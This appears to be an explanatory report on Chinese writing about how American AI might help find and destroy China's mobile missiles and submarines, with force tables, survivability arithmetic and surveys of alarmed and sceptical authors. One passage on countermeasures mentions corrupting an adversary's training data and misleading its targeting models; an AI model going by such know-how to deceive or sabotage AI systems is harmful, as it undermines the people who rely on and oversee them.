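# Chinese Fears That AI Could Undermine China's Nuclear Second Strike

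## What is a secure second strike, and why has China doubted its own?

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. China has tried to build a force that could deliver one since its first nuclear test in 1964, but for much of that time its leaders were not confident that they had it. In recent years, Chinese strategists have begun to write that American artificial intelligence could help the United States find and destroy China's mobile missiles and missile submarines before they fire. Foreign analysts now ask whether this fear helps explain the growth of China's arsenal and the Chinese military's own interest in AI, and what it means for arms control. The fear grew out of older ones about missile defence, precision weapons and satellites, which came from the view that a country can get by with relatively few nuclear weapons.

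### The basic terms

If a large power with a thousand nuclear warheads attacks a small power's twenty single-warhead missiles before they can be launched, it is carrying out a first strike. The attack is also counterforce because it targets weapons rather than cities, and the term includes conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Whatever the small power can still fire afterwards is its second strike. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of its weapons, and the means to command them, are left after the attack.

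The large power can gain from striking first even if some of the twenty missiles survive. If it destroys eighteen and its interceptors shoot down one of the remaining two, one warhead reaches its cities instead of twenty. Strategists call this damage limitation. When neither side can prevent the other's retaliation, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, and neither has much reason to strike first. How much retaliation is too much to risk is a political judgement.

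### A small arsenal and an uncertain attacker

China kept its arsenal small and hard to count. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) recounts that Mao Zedong wanted the bomb to stop other countries from using theirs for "nuclear blackmail". He and his successors held that a "lean and effective" arsenal was enough for that. In 1964 China also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as no first use, which it restated in a November 2025 white paper.

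*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), a study of how Chinese experts saw American forces, calls the resulting strategy assured retaliation. China would absorb a nuclear attack and then do unacceptable damage in return, at a time and place of its choosing. The doctrinal texts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describe only one kind of nuclear campaign, the counterstrike. China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes sense for a country that expects to strike second and does not need to retaliate quickly.

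But China's force had to survive a first strike before it could retaliate. By the mid-1990s China had about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, all DF-5s. Crews had to fill them with liquid fuel before launch, and an attacker could hit both the missiles and the fuel stores while they did so. China's first missile submarine never made a deterrent patrol. Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that China had to rely on "quantitative ambiguity" at the time. It did not disclose how many weapons it had, so an attacker that destroyed every missile it knew about could not be sure it had destroyed them all. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang calls the result first-strike uncertainty.

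Some arithmetic shows why this protection is fragile. If the attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each missile, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of destroying all *N* missiles is *p*^*N*. Against twenty missiles, a 90 per cent chance per missile gives about a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. If better intelligence raises *p* to 99 per cent, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Against two hundred missiles, the same improvement raises the chance from less than one in a billion to about 13 per cent, and on average two missiles still survive.

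This result depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If all two hundred launchers hide in the same way, one discovery about that method could expose most of them together, and the large force would be much less safe than the formula implies. One mistaken assumption by the attacker could also spare a whole group. Variety therefore protects a force, as size does, and China's force in the 1990s was neither large nor varied. Missile defence makes a small force's problem worse because, as Li argues, a small number of interceptors can stop the very few missiles that survive.

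Chinese experts have never agreed on how many surviving weapons are enough. The political scientist Avery Goldstein argued that during the Cold War, the possibility of a single Chinese missile getting through was sufficient. By 2014, some of the people Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in Beijing wanted more. One said that American leaders would have to be certain China could hit back, and another said that at least ten missiles should be able to penetrate American defences. A Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue wanted China to have a hundred more missiles than the United States had interceptors, however many that was. Under a stricter standard, a smaller improvement in American intelligence would look like a threat.

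### Asymmetric strategic stability

Chinese authors call the relationship they want with the United States asymmetric strategic stability. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, reviews about four dozen Chinese-language publications, most of them from 2017 to 2022. Most of the Chinese authors define strategic stability much as Western theorists do, as a condition in which rivals have no incentive to escalate to nuclear war or to race each other in arms. Asymmetric strategic stability holds between unequal arsenals. The smaller force can be far smaller, so long as it can survive an attack and inflict enough punishment in return.

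On this view, China is a "medium" nuclear power, like Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and does not need parity with the "great" ones. Writing in 2021, Hu Gaochen of Tsinghua University compared 320 Chinese warheads with 5,800 American ones, and added that many of the American warheads were on missiles ready for use while China kept its own in storage. No author in the CNA sample urged China to match the United States overall, though they disagreed about how large the arsenal should be.

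The concept requires the stronger side, the United States, not to develop the means to remove China's ability to retaliate. If it does, China has to build up its forces until the balance returns. The reasoning is ordinary deterrence theory, which has long held that a small force can deter if it survives, and it does not depend on favoring China. An American reader may still find it convenient for China, since it treats Chinese growth as restoring the balance that American improvements upset. Li makes a version of that claim in a Brookings publication, writing that growth in China's arsenal "helps ensure mutual nuclear retaliatory capabilities".

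The harder problem is that the United States has never clearly accepted being vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation. Some Americans consider this vulnerability unavoidable. Others refuse to accept it, partly because they expect China to take more risks in a conventional war if it feels safe from nuclear attack.

A weaker power has to convince its rival that it can retaliate, but it also has to hide the weapons it would use. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recommend "strategic transparency and tactical secrecy", meaning that China should advertise its strength and resolve while concealing deployments and technical details. This approach works only as long as the other side cannot find the deployments.

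### What worried Chinese strategists before AI

Cunningham and Fravel studied the debate before AI entered it, using PLA doctrinal texts, more than sixty articles from a journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the 2014 interviews. They could not interview planners or operators from the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was then called, so their findings reflect the opinion of the expert community around the force.

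Chinese experts considered missile defence the most serious threat. The United States was already deploying it, and they expected it to grow without limit. They did not believe that the radars and interceptors in East Asia were there only to counter North Korea, because the system seemed far more capable than that required. Many thought the United States wanted "absolute security", meaning its own security at everyone else's expense.

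They were much less alarmed by American precision weapons. They paid closest attention to Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme to hit distant targets quickly with non-nuclear warheads. Most did not think it made a disarming attack on China's nuclear forces more likely. A minority worried that an American president might launch a conventional attack, betting that China would not respond with nuclear weapons. One interviewee imagined the United States destroying a Chinese nuclear missile, claiming to have mistaken it for a conventional one, and then doing the same again until little of China's nuclear force was left.

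If its nuclear forces came under conventional attack, China would have to either break its no-first-use pledge by responding with nuclear weapons or risk losing those forces piece by piece. Interviewees said the government had decided what it would do but would not make the decision public, which left any attacker to guess. Ten years later, Cheng judges that China still keeps to no first use in doctrine and in operations, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat.

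Most experts were calm about precision weapons, partly because a force hardened against nuclear attack should also withstand a smaller conventional one. They were calm mainly because the United States could not find China's mobile missiles, and fast, accurate weapons were of little use without a location. Chinese writers knew that this calm depended on American intelligence staying poor. Kaufman and Waidelich note that as early as 2002, Chinese researchers had pointed out that satellites could help a country track and strike an opponent's nuclear forces.

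By the early 2010s the worry had become more specific. One scholar at the Academy of Military Science feared that an aircraft or other platform carrying sensors, electronic warfare equipment and weapons together could find a mobile missile and destroy it at once, without the delay of passing the target to someone else. China would then lose the warning time it counted on. In the worst case, the United States would combine all its programmes, using accurate intelligence to find China's nuclear force, conventional or nuclear weapons to destroy most of it, and missile defence to stop the remainder. Li's 2025 essay describes a similar combination, with American efforts to watch mobile missiles from space and to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific. Later Chinese authors who wrote about AI focused mostly on how it could help find China's nuclear forces.

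### China's forces in 2026

China began to solve its mid-1990s problem when it deployed solid-fuelled missiles on mobile launchers. These vehicles carry, raise and fire a missile, and they survive by moving and hiding. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel counted roughly forty missiles that could reach the continental United States, and the expert forecasts they found most plausible were for an eventual 100 or 200. The force has since grown well beyond that, for reasons that are still disputed. The table regroups the July 2026 count in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

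| Force | Basing | Launchers | Warheads assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B, intercontinental | Silo | 320 | 150 |
| DF-5 series, intercontinental | Silo | 23 | 71 |
| DF-31A/AG, intercontinental | Mobile launcher | 104 | 104 |
| DF-41, intercontinental | Mobile launcher | 28 | 84 |
| DF-26, intermediate range | Mobile launcher | 300 | 100 |
| JL-3, on six Jin-class submarines | Submarine | 72 | 72 |
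| H-6N bomber | Aircraft | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **867** | **601** |

Several of these numbers are uncertain. The figure of 28 DF-41 launchers comes from counting garages at bases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026), and the figure of 84 warheads is based on the assumption that every DF-41 carries three. The DF-26 can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the table is based on the assumption that about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. Many of the new silos may be empty. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them, but Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields by commercial satellite, had not found enough evidence to corroborate this.

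*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 in January 2026. The web summary of *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still gives the earlier figure of 600, from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The table in the 2026 edition, however, adds 19 warheads for launchers not yet in service to the 601 above, for a total of 620. The yearbook and the *Bulletin* are not independent sources, because the same researchers produce both estimates. The Pentagon separately estimated that the total was in the "low 600s" through 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

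The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,400. Including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, the totals are 5,042 and 5,420. The gap between the United States and China is even wider in readiness. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the United States had about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, and China perhaps 34.

The parts of China's nuclear force survive in different ways. China cannot hide its silos, and private analysts found the three new fields in 2021. The missiles inside are protected by their number and, increasingly, by the prospect that China would fire them before the attacking warheads land, which the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.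 Scholars disagree about whether launch on warning fits China's no-first-use policy. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel classed it as a first-use posture, whereas Cheng treats it as a change in readiness that is compatible with no first use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* estimates that China's submarines, which can hide at sea, now patrol continuously with nuclear weapons aboard but cannot hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate. Only the mobile intercontinental missiles, with 188 warheads on 132 launchers, can both hide and strike the continental United States. The submarines and mobile missiles together carry about 260 of the 601 assigned warheads, and the survival of those 260 depends mainly on the United States not knowing where they are.

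## What do Chinese writers say American AI could do to China's nuclear forces?

By 2019 several Chinese scholars were writing that AI could help the United States find the missiles and submarines that China hides. For China to retaliate, some of its weapons must survive the first attack, receive the order to fire, and get their warheads past American missile defences. Other Chinese authors soon wrote that AI could interfere with each of these steps and also leave China's leaders less time to decide. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), however, argue in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* that AI will change conventional war but leave nuclear deterrence intact.

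### Finding the launchers and submarines

Satellites, drones and radars collect more images and signals than human analysts can examine. A missile launcher may show up in one photograph and drive away before anyone looks at it. Software trained on earlier images can pick out the few new ones that seem to show a launcher and check them against radio intercepts or records of past movements. If that takes minutes instead of days, the launcher may still be there when a weapon arrives.

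Luo Yi warned in the magazine *World Affairs* in 2019 that AI might raise the risk of nuclear war. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Zhaozu and Xia Liangbing wrote about AI's effect on nuclear weapons in the journal *Cruise Missiles* in 2020. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites both articles for the argument that AI and autonomous weapons could search for, track and target an opponent's nuclear forces more accurately. That would weaken the opponent's second strike, shorten its time to decide and make its command systems more tempting targets.

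In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, a chapter of Saalman's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai expects AI to improve intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the gathering and processing of information on an opponent's forces. AI could also improve automatic target recognition, in which software identifies a vehicle or ship without a human looking at the image, and terminal guidance, which steers a weapon at the end of its flight. Cai writes that these advances "may seriously weaken nuclear force survivability", and that China and Russia have the most to lose because they rely mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles.

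Cai hedges this a good deal, writing that recognising targets and merging data from different sensors "remains extremely difficult" and that AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Better surveillance might reassure each side about what the other is doing, and better early warning might prevent a mistaken launch. The chapter's most dramatic claim, that AI is likely to upset the nuclear balance by 2040, comes from a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report drew on three workshops in 2017, which are weak evidence for a specific date.

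Cai also draws on the Chinese scholar Feng Shuai's idea that, with enough data, the side that leads in AI could estimate how likely the other side is to retaliate and how much damage that retaliation would do. China once relied on an attacker's doubt about how many missiles China had. An American president who trusted an AI estimate of how many Chinese warheads would survive a strike might have less of that doubt, even if the estimate was wrong.

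*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates long passages from Chinese articles, and several of the writers are more alarmed than Cai. One writes that technologically advanced countries can already discover, identify, track and destroy mobile and hidden launchers, and that improvements in AI will therefore threaten second-strike forces. A country with that ability could hope to limit the damage if a nuclear crisis got out of control, or to destroy its opponent's nuclear force in a single strike. Another writes that AI would not have to remove an opponent's ability to retaliate, because "it is enough to weaken the credibility" of retaliation. By that standard, a search system that misses many launchers could still do harm. Chinese experts who want at least ten missiles to get through would worry about such a system sooner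 than those who think one is enough.

The argument about submarines depends more on geography. Alex Lewis Richter, who surveyed Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons for the Jamestown Foundation in 2025, found analysts who expect underwater drones to wait at the narrow passages that missile submarines have to use. The drones would be cheap enough to deploy in large numbers, and one that identified a submarine could follow it, help attack it or keep it out of certain waters. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in December 2024 that researchers were studying this problem because China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers, and they perform worse. China could use the same drones against American submarines, but it would lose more if both fleets were exposed, because it has six missile submarines and the United States has 14.

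### Striking without nuclear weapons

Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2018 that better guidance and information networks had enabled long-range conventional weapons to threaten nuclear forces. Most Chinese experts had been calm about such weapons because the United States could not find China's mobile missiles. They would lose that reason for calm if the United States could find the missiles with AI.

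AI might also make the weapons themselves more effective. One passage that Su and Yuan translate describes precision weapons that manoeuvre better and hit more accurately because AI has collected and analysed data for them. Its author is thinking mainly of attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry nuclear orders. Cai, citing the American naval scholar James Holmes, adds that AI could help conventional munitions destroy hardened silos, which would remove another reason not to worry.

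Cai thinks leaders would threaten a conventional strike more readily than a nuclear one, which makes the threat useful for applying pressure in a crisis. The threatened country might back down. It might also use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, in response to an attack that had destroyed only some of them, or by accident in the confusion.

A related worry is entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, networks or bases, so that an attack on one also damages the other. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University writes that Beijing is increasingly concerned about entanglement. The government's November 2025 arms control white paper was the first to give a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI.

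The best-known Chinese text on drones is an article by Xu Lin and two co-authors, published on 20 July 2021 in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. They described AI as a key variable for global strategic stability. According to Richter's summary for the Jamestown Foundation, they expected drone swarms to get through several layers of air defence and strike first at the forces China would need for a nuclear counterattack. Richter lists missile launchers, command posts and early warning systems among the possible targets. Xu and his co-authors called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other. Richter also cites a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun on the military uses of AI.

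A drone can search for a target and attack as soon as it finds one, which revives the older Chinese fear of an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons. An author in Su and Yuan's collection describes unmanned systems that find hidden nuclear weapons and attack them at once. The drones would still have to reach the right part of China and survive there long enough to search it, and Chinese sceptics emphasise their limited range.

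The phrase "unilaterally assured destruction" also appears in a passage from that collection that is not about drones. Its author argues that AI could let even a country without nuclear weapons disarm a nuclear power with conventional weapons. Some governments would then want the ability to strike first for bargaining, even if they never meant to use it. In this version of the fear, the United States could gain from AI without attacking, because China would be more likely to back down in a crisis.

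### Cutting the links to the weapons

China could not retaliate with its surviving missiles if commanders were unable to order the crews to fire. In October 2021, analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that AI-aided cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems. Other Chinese authors in the Jamestown Foundation survey write that AI software agents could search large amounts of data for weak points in a network, including flaws unknown to its owners, and that malicious code could use AI to rewrite itself and avoid detection.

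The university's analysts were especially worried about speed. A government under such an attack would have little time to detect it, work out who was behind it and issue a warning. A government that planned to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, a posture China has been moving towards, might feel pressure to fire while its command system still worked. Some Chinese authors also fear "smart intrusions" by terrorists or third countries that want to set nuclear powers against each other. In *The AI Trend in American Military Strategy and Its Impact*, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence more broadly, because it spreads easily and is hard to trace to its source, and a government cannot threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify.

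As a precedent, Chinese experts cite the Bush and Obama administrations, which tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme with cyber operations. They also recognise that defenders can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks and repair them. Some expect a long race in which each side keeps finding holes in the other's systems and closing its own. An author in Su and Yuan's collection still thinks the more advanced country would have a large advantage in its first attack, because its software could search for the opponent's weaknesses while hiding its own.

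In an April 2025 article for the Shanghai news site *The Paper*, Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, described several ways in which countries make nuclear escalation more likely by building AI into their own NC3 systems. The risk applies to China's systems as much as to American ones. A promise that humans will decide on any launch does not remove it, because AI could still sort the warning data or suggest the options.

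### Stopping the missiles that survive

AI could also improve missile defence, the American programme that already worried Chinese experts most. A missile can release decoys along with its warhead, and the defender has to tell them apart within minutes. One author whom Su and Yuan translate expects deep learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples, to help a defender detect and track incoming missiles and choose which to shoot at first. Cai lists missile defence among the uses of AI that would reduce a country's confidence in its second strike, and gives no offsetting benefit for it.

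An example with invented numbers shows why this matters more when AI also helps the attacker. Suppose China has 100 warheads on hidden launchers. An American attack destroys 90 of them and interceptors stop half the rest, so five reach their targets. If better tracking raises the interceptors' success rate to 70 per cent, three get through. If better intelligence instead lets the attacker destroy 95 warheads, and the interceptors still stop half the rest, an average of 2.5 get through. With both improvements, the average falls to 1.5. The real effect could be larger, because when fewer warheads arrive, a defender with a fixed stock of interceptors can fire more at each one.

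### Leaving Beijing less time

If the United States can find a target, choose a weapon and attack within minutes, China has only those minutes to move its launchers or decide whether to fire. One author in the Su and Yuan collection argues that leaders in this position would feel more pressure to strike first. They might instead build more dangerous weapons to make up for a weaker deterrent, and the resulting arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI systems.

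Huang Zhong of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies worries more about what the leading country would do. In *Intelligent Weapons* (2020), Huang expects a country that is ahead in AI to become more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons or threaten to. Huang also expects that a country losing a conventional war fought with AI might use small nuclear weapons to regain the initiative in one area. In the abstract, these are predictions about states in general, although Huang also writes there that China's rise will face more security tests.

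People cannot easily see how an AI system reaches its conclusions, a problem on which Yuan cites Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article on AI and global strategic stability in the journal *Global Review*, and work by the American scholar Michael Horowitz. Neither government could be sure what the other's system would recommend, or why, so in a crisis Beijing would have to guess at this as well as at the intentions of American leaders. Chinese researchers were still asking about decision time in 2026, when *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, from the Tsinghua University research centre CISS, opened with the question of whether shorter decision cycles and more visible military operations will make crises worse.

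### Ding and Jiang on American programmes

Ding Yi, a researcher at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao give the fullest recent statement of the whole argument in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025). They divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the temptation to strike first, and arms race stability, and argue that American military AI damages both.

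They organize their evidence by the OODA loop, a model of combat in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. They start with conventional forces because they believe AI is spreading from these to nuclear forces. The table lists their main examples.

| Stage | American activity | What Ding and Jiang say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in April 2017 | It analyses large amounts of video to speed up target identification |
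| Observe | University of Missouri research on satellite images | Deep-learning software found suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites |
| Observe | RQ-170 stealth drones that secretly drop sensors | Software combines the data into updated pictures of mobile missile positions and patrols |
| Orient and decide | Global Information Dominance Experiments | The exercises include predicting the movements of submarines and missiles that may carry nuclear warheads |
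| Orient and decide | Upgrade of a system that sends orders to nuclear forces | New data storage and memory help commanders retrieve and check data |
| Act | AI-piloted F-16 and the new B-21 bomber | A nuclear-capable bomber might one day attack without a crew |

The observation examples matter most for China's hidden forces, and they vary in strength. The Missouri team's software did find military sites in China, but these were air-defence sites, prepared positions that a satellite can photograph repeatedly, while a nuclear launcher can drive away. For the RQ-170, Ding and Jiang cite a 2015 article by the American scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, published two years before Project Maven began. Perhaps their most direct evidence is a 2018 Reuters report about a secret Pentagon AI programme to find hidden nuclear missiles, which they cite as evidence that the American military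 is using AI to predict missile launches.

Some of Ding and Jiang's other examples have little to do with AI. New storage and memory in a communications system are ordinary modernisation. Judging by their description, the new warhead components, which help a weapon detonate at a more precise moment, are too. By counting all of this as AI, Ding and Jiang make the American effort look more unified than their evidence shows.

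Much of their evidence about American programmes comes from American and British publications. Cai's chapter also relies on American research, and two PLA analysts whom Su and Yuan quote were following a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. These Chinese texts therefore give little independent evidence of what American AI can do, but they show that Chinese scholars read American claims about finding nuclear weapons and take them seriously.

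From this evidence, Ding and Jiang argue that AI could make an American first strike more attractive by improving nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them, by improving ISR so that China's missile bases and submarines are easier to find and destroy, and by strengthening American defences against whatever China fired back. On defence, they cite the Missile Defense Agency's work to use machine learning in tracking and identifying targets. They also cite Pathfinder, a system that analyses data from radars and other sensors in the far north of North America. Pathfinder has detected and tracked small drones, which is much easier than picking out a warhead among decoys in space.

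The argument depends mostly on the second of these changes. American ballistic missiles can already reach China, so better aircraft or guidance adds little until the United States knows where to aim. Yet Ding and Jiang discuss the exposure of China's forces only briefly. They do not estimate how many launchers or submarines the United States could find, how long it could track them or how many China would have left.

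They spend more time on how a crisis could escalate. American policy requires a human to confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they doubt that this is enough protection. One reason is that people may have less time to decide. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University team, working closely with the American military, that cut the time for a decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, though they do not specify what kind of decision it was. The other reason is that people trust machines too much, accepting a computer's output without checking it and assuming that the safety checks from an old system still apply to a new one. Ding and Jiang point to Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to pick out suspected targets in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its choices.

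The AI could easily be wrong. It would have very little real data on nuclear crises to learn from. It might not be able to tell an attack on conventional forces from an attack on nuclear ones, especially at sites that serve both, and an enemy could feed it false radar signals. Ding and Jiang also suspect that American developers would build their hostility towards China into the software, making it recommend aggressive action more often, though they give no example of a system that does this.

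Chinese writers fear American AI both because it could find China's missiles and because it makes mistakes. Either could lead to a first strike. A US president might order one because an AI system had located nearly all of China's launchers, or because it had wrongly reported that it had. China would suffer the attack in either case, but if the report was wrong, the United States would also suffer retaliation it had not expected.

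Later in 2025, Yang Nan also assessed American AI weapons and their strategic effects in the journal *Contemporary International Relations*. Yuan cites the article to show how closely Chinese analysts follow the subject. The most recent military articles Yuan cites are more about what AI can do for commanders. In March 2026, Li Teng and colleagues wrote about using it to speed up the OODA loop, and another 2026 article, by Deng Xiaolin and colleagues, was about generative AI in future wars.

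### The countermeasures Chinese authors expect

Ding and Jiang believe China will have to respond, and they describe much of the response as already under way. The first part is to make its nuclear forces harder to destroy or stop. They point to the mobile DF-41, which can carry several warheads aimed at different targets, and the DF-17, a shorter-range hypersonic missile. They also say China should hide its second-strike forces better. They do not say how many warheads China needs.

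The second part is to attack the American system that searches for Chinese launchers. Ding and Jiang want China to weaken American surveillance, command and nuclear strike forces, and they list Chinese progress in electronic warfare, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, drones and anti-submarine warfare. Some of these could blind or jam the system's sensors. Anti-submarine weapons could instead threaten the American second strike. Ding and Jiang acknowledge that the contest could become a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe, but they blame the United States for starting it.

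Ding and Jiang think China should also use more AI itself. They recommend better chips, algorithms and data storage, along with better early warning and command systems. They expect these improvements to make a crisis safer by giving Chinese leaders more time to decide and more reliable information.

Other Chinese authors describe cheaper countermeasures. A passage in Su and Yuan's collection notes that a country can disguise its mobile launchers or change their design so that software trained on older pictures fails to recognise them. It could also try to corrupt the training data. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, the 2021 *PLA Daily* article warned that an opponent that knew how a model weighed information could similarly mislead it by showing it some things and hiding others. To protect against cyberattacks, writers in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommended backup networks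 and a less predictable layout, to make the system harder for an intruder to map.

Ding and Jiang also suggest that China urge all nuclear powers to give up launching on warning, because a false alarm could start a war. But the better early warning they recommend would make it easier for China itself to launch on warning.

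## How widely is the fear held, and does it reach policy?

The fear is common among Chinese authors who write about AI and nuclear weapons, but some reject it, and there is little public evidence that China's leaders share it. The sceptics accept that AI will change conventional war but doubt that it can find and destroy enough of China's nuclear weapons to undermine its second strike.

### The sceptics' case

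Jia of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang of Peking University published the fullest sceptical argument in the *Journal of International Studies* in 2020. They thought other Chinese scholars overrated AI because those scholars did not look closely at what it did. AI, in their view, was a data-processing tool that worked well on tasks with clear limits, clear rules and easily scored results, such as playing Go or recognising images. They complained that scholars drew large conclusions from a few spectacular cases. One newspaper article had argued from the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, that computers could imitate human intuition and might soon transform military command.

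Jia and Wang also criticised Feng Shuai for writing that intelligent weapons could bring casualties close to zero. Cai Cuihong's 2019 chapter had relied on another of Feng's ideas, that the leading side in AI could estimate how likely its opponent was to retaliate. Jia and Wang give a reason to doubt this idea too. The software they describe looks for correlations in data, and many of the things that influence a government in a crisis may never be recorded as data.

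They call AI an "enabler", meaning that it makes existing weapons and networks work better without starting a new era of war. They concede, in the passages that Su and Yuan translate, that AI could in theory improve surveillance of another country's nuclear weapons, "but in reality it is not so simple". They expect the major powers' nuclear weapons to survive even if surveillance improves, and they expect AI to do little to stop those weapons in flight.

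The Jamestown Foundation survey summarises the practical reasons given in the journal. Drones have less range than ballistic missiles, and their conventional explosives do little damage to a hardened silo. Mobile launchers can shelter in mountain caves and other remote places. Underwater drones would have to cover a huge area of sea to track and destroy submarines, and no country could deploy enough of them.

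These are good objections to the drone swarms in the 2021 *PLA Daily* article, which would have to reach and destroy their targets without help. They are much weaker against the scenario Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao fear, in which AI helps to find a launcher and another weapon destroys it. A drone that cannot destroy a silo can still report where a launcher is parked, and the United States does not need AI to find silos. The article's description of AI is also out of date, though the size of the mountains and oceans is as much of an obstacle as it was in 2020.

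Most of the article is about conventional war, where Jia and Wang think AI helps to keep the peace. China and the United States can each already destroy the other's "key nodes", such as command centres, airfields and radar stations. Both hold back because both would lose badly in a war. AI-guided drones would make these attacks more effective and the deterrent stronger. But some command centres and radars may serve nuclear forces as well as conventional ones. If AI makes them easier to destroy, that supports the alarmed authors' fear about nuclear command, control and communications, even if every launcher survives.

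### What the two sides disagree about

Cai has written on both sides. In 2019 Cai thought that AI might seriously weaken the survivability of nuclear forces. In a 2022 article with Dai Liting, part of which Su and Yuan translate, the judgement is that second-strike weapons can still survive an attack and get through missile defences "in the foreseeable future". Cai and Dai mention unsolved problems with data in reconnaissance and targeting, and they do not expect major powers to change their nuclear strategies because of AI. (The passage follows the steps of Jia and Wang's argument so closely that it may not be an independent judgement.)

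The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2019 chapter repeated a forecast for 2040, while the 2022 article is explicitly about the short term. Cai and Dai also warn that someone could tamper with the data an AI system relies on, that AI surveillance could leave leaders less time to decide, and that an accident could send a false signal in a crisis. A Chinese scholar can therefore believe that the missiles are safe for now and still think that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

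The deeper disagreement is over what counts as a threat. Jia and Wang ask whether enough weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who wrote a 2019 report on AI and international security, argue that AI is a threat even if it only makes retaliation less credible.

The Chinese debate contains very few real numbers, but an invented example shows how a sceptic and an alarmed author could accept the same figures and still disagree. Suppose an American attack could destroy half of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers today, and AI raised this to three-quarters. The number left would fall from 66 to 33. A sceptic could reasonably say that 33 launchers could still carry out a second strike. An alarmed author could reply that American interceptors would have half as many missiles to stop, and that an American president might start to wonder whether the rest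 could be stopped too.

### Counting the articles

Several researchers have tried to measure Chinese opinion by reading many articles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020). The paper covers 58 journal articles on AI and future weapons, published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. It uses the same framework for every article to record how each author expected AI to affect military capabilities and strategic stability.

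The authors expected AI to improve the detection, targeting and striking of military targets. They also believed it would undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. Their two most common arguments were that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation, and that it could reduce the ability to retaliate. Fear for China's second strike was therefore one of the main themes of this literature before 2021.

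CSET lists three American systems that worried the Chinese authors: an anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. They thought these could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems or cut the time China has to respond to an attack. Surprisingly, none of the three is a tool for finding missile launchers. CSET mentions a system that would track China's mobile launchers automatically only in its own advice to the American military, as an example of something to think hard about before building.

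Later surveys used different samples and came to different conclusions.

| Survey | Texts | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first study | 58 articles, 2016–2020 | AI and future weapons | AI undermines stability and may reduce the ability to retaliate |
| Kaufman and Waidelich | About four dozen publications, mostly 2017–2022 | Deterrence and strategic stability | Wide concern for the second strike, but AI is not among the main causes listed |
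| Su and Yuan | Articles and official texts, mostly to 2022 | AI in military and nuclear command | Experts disagree about the effect on deterrence |

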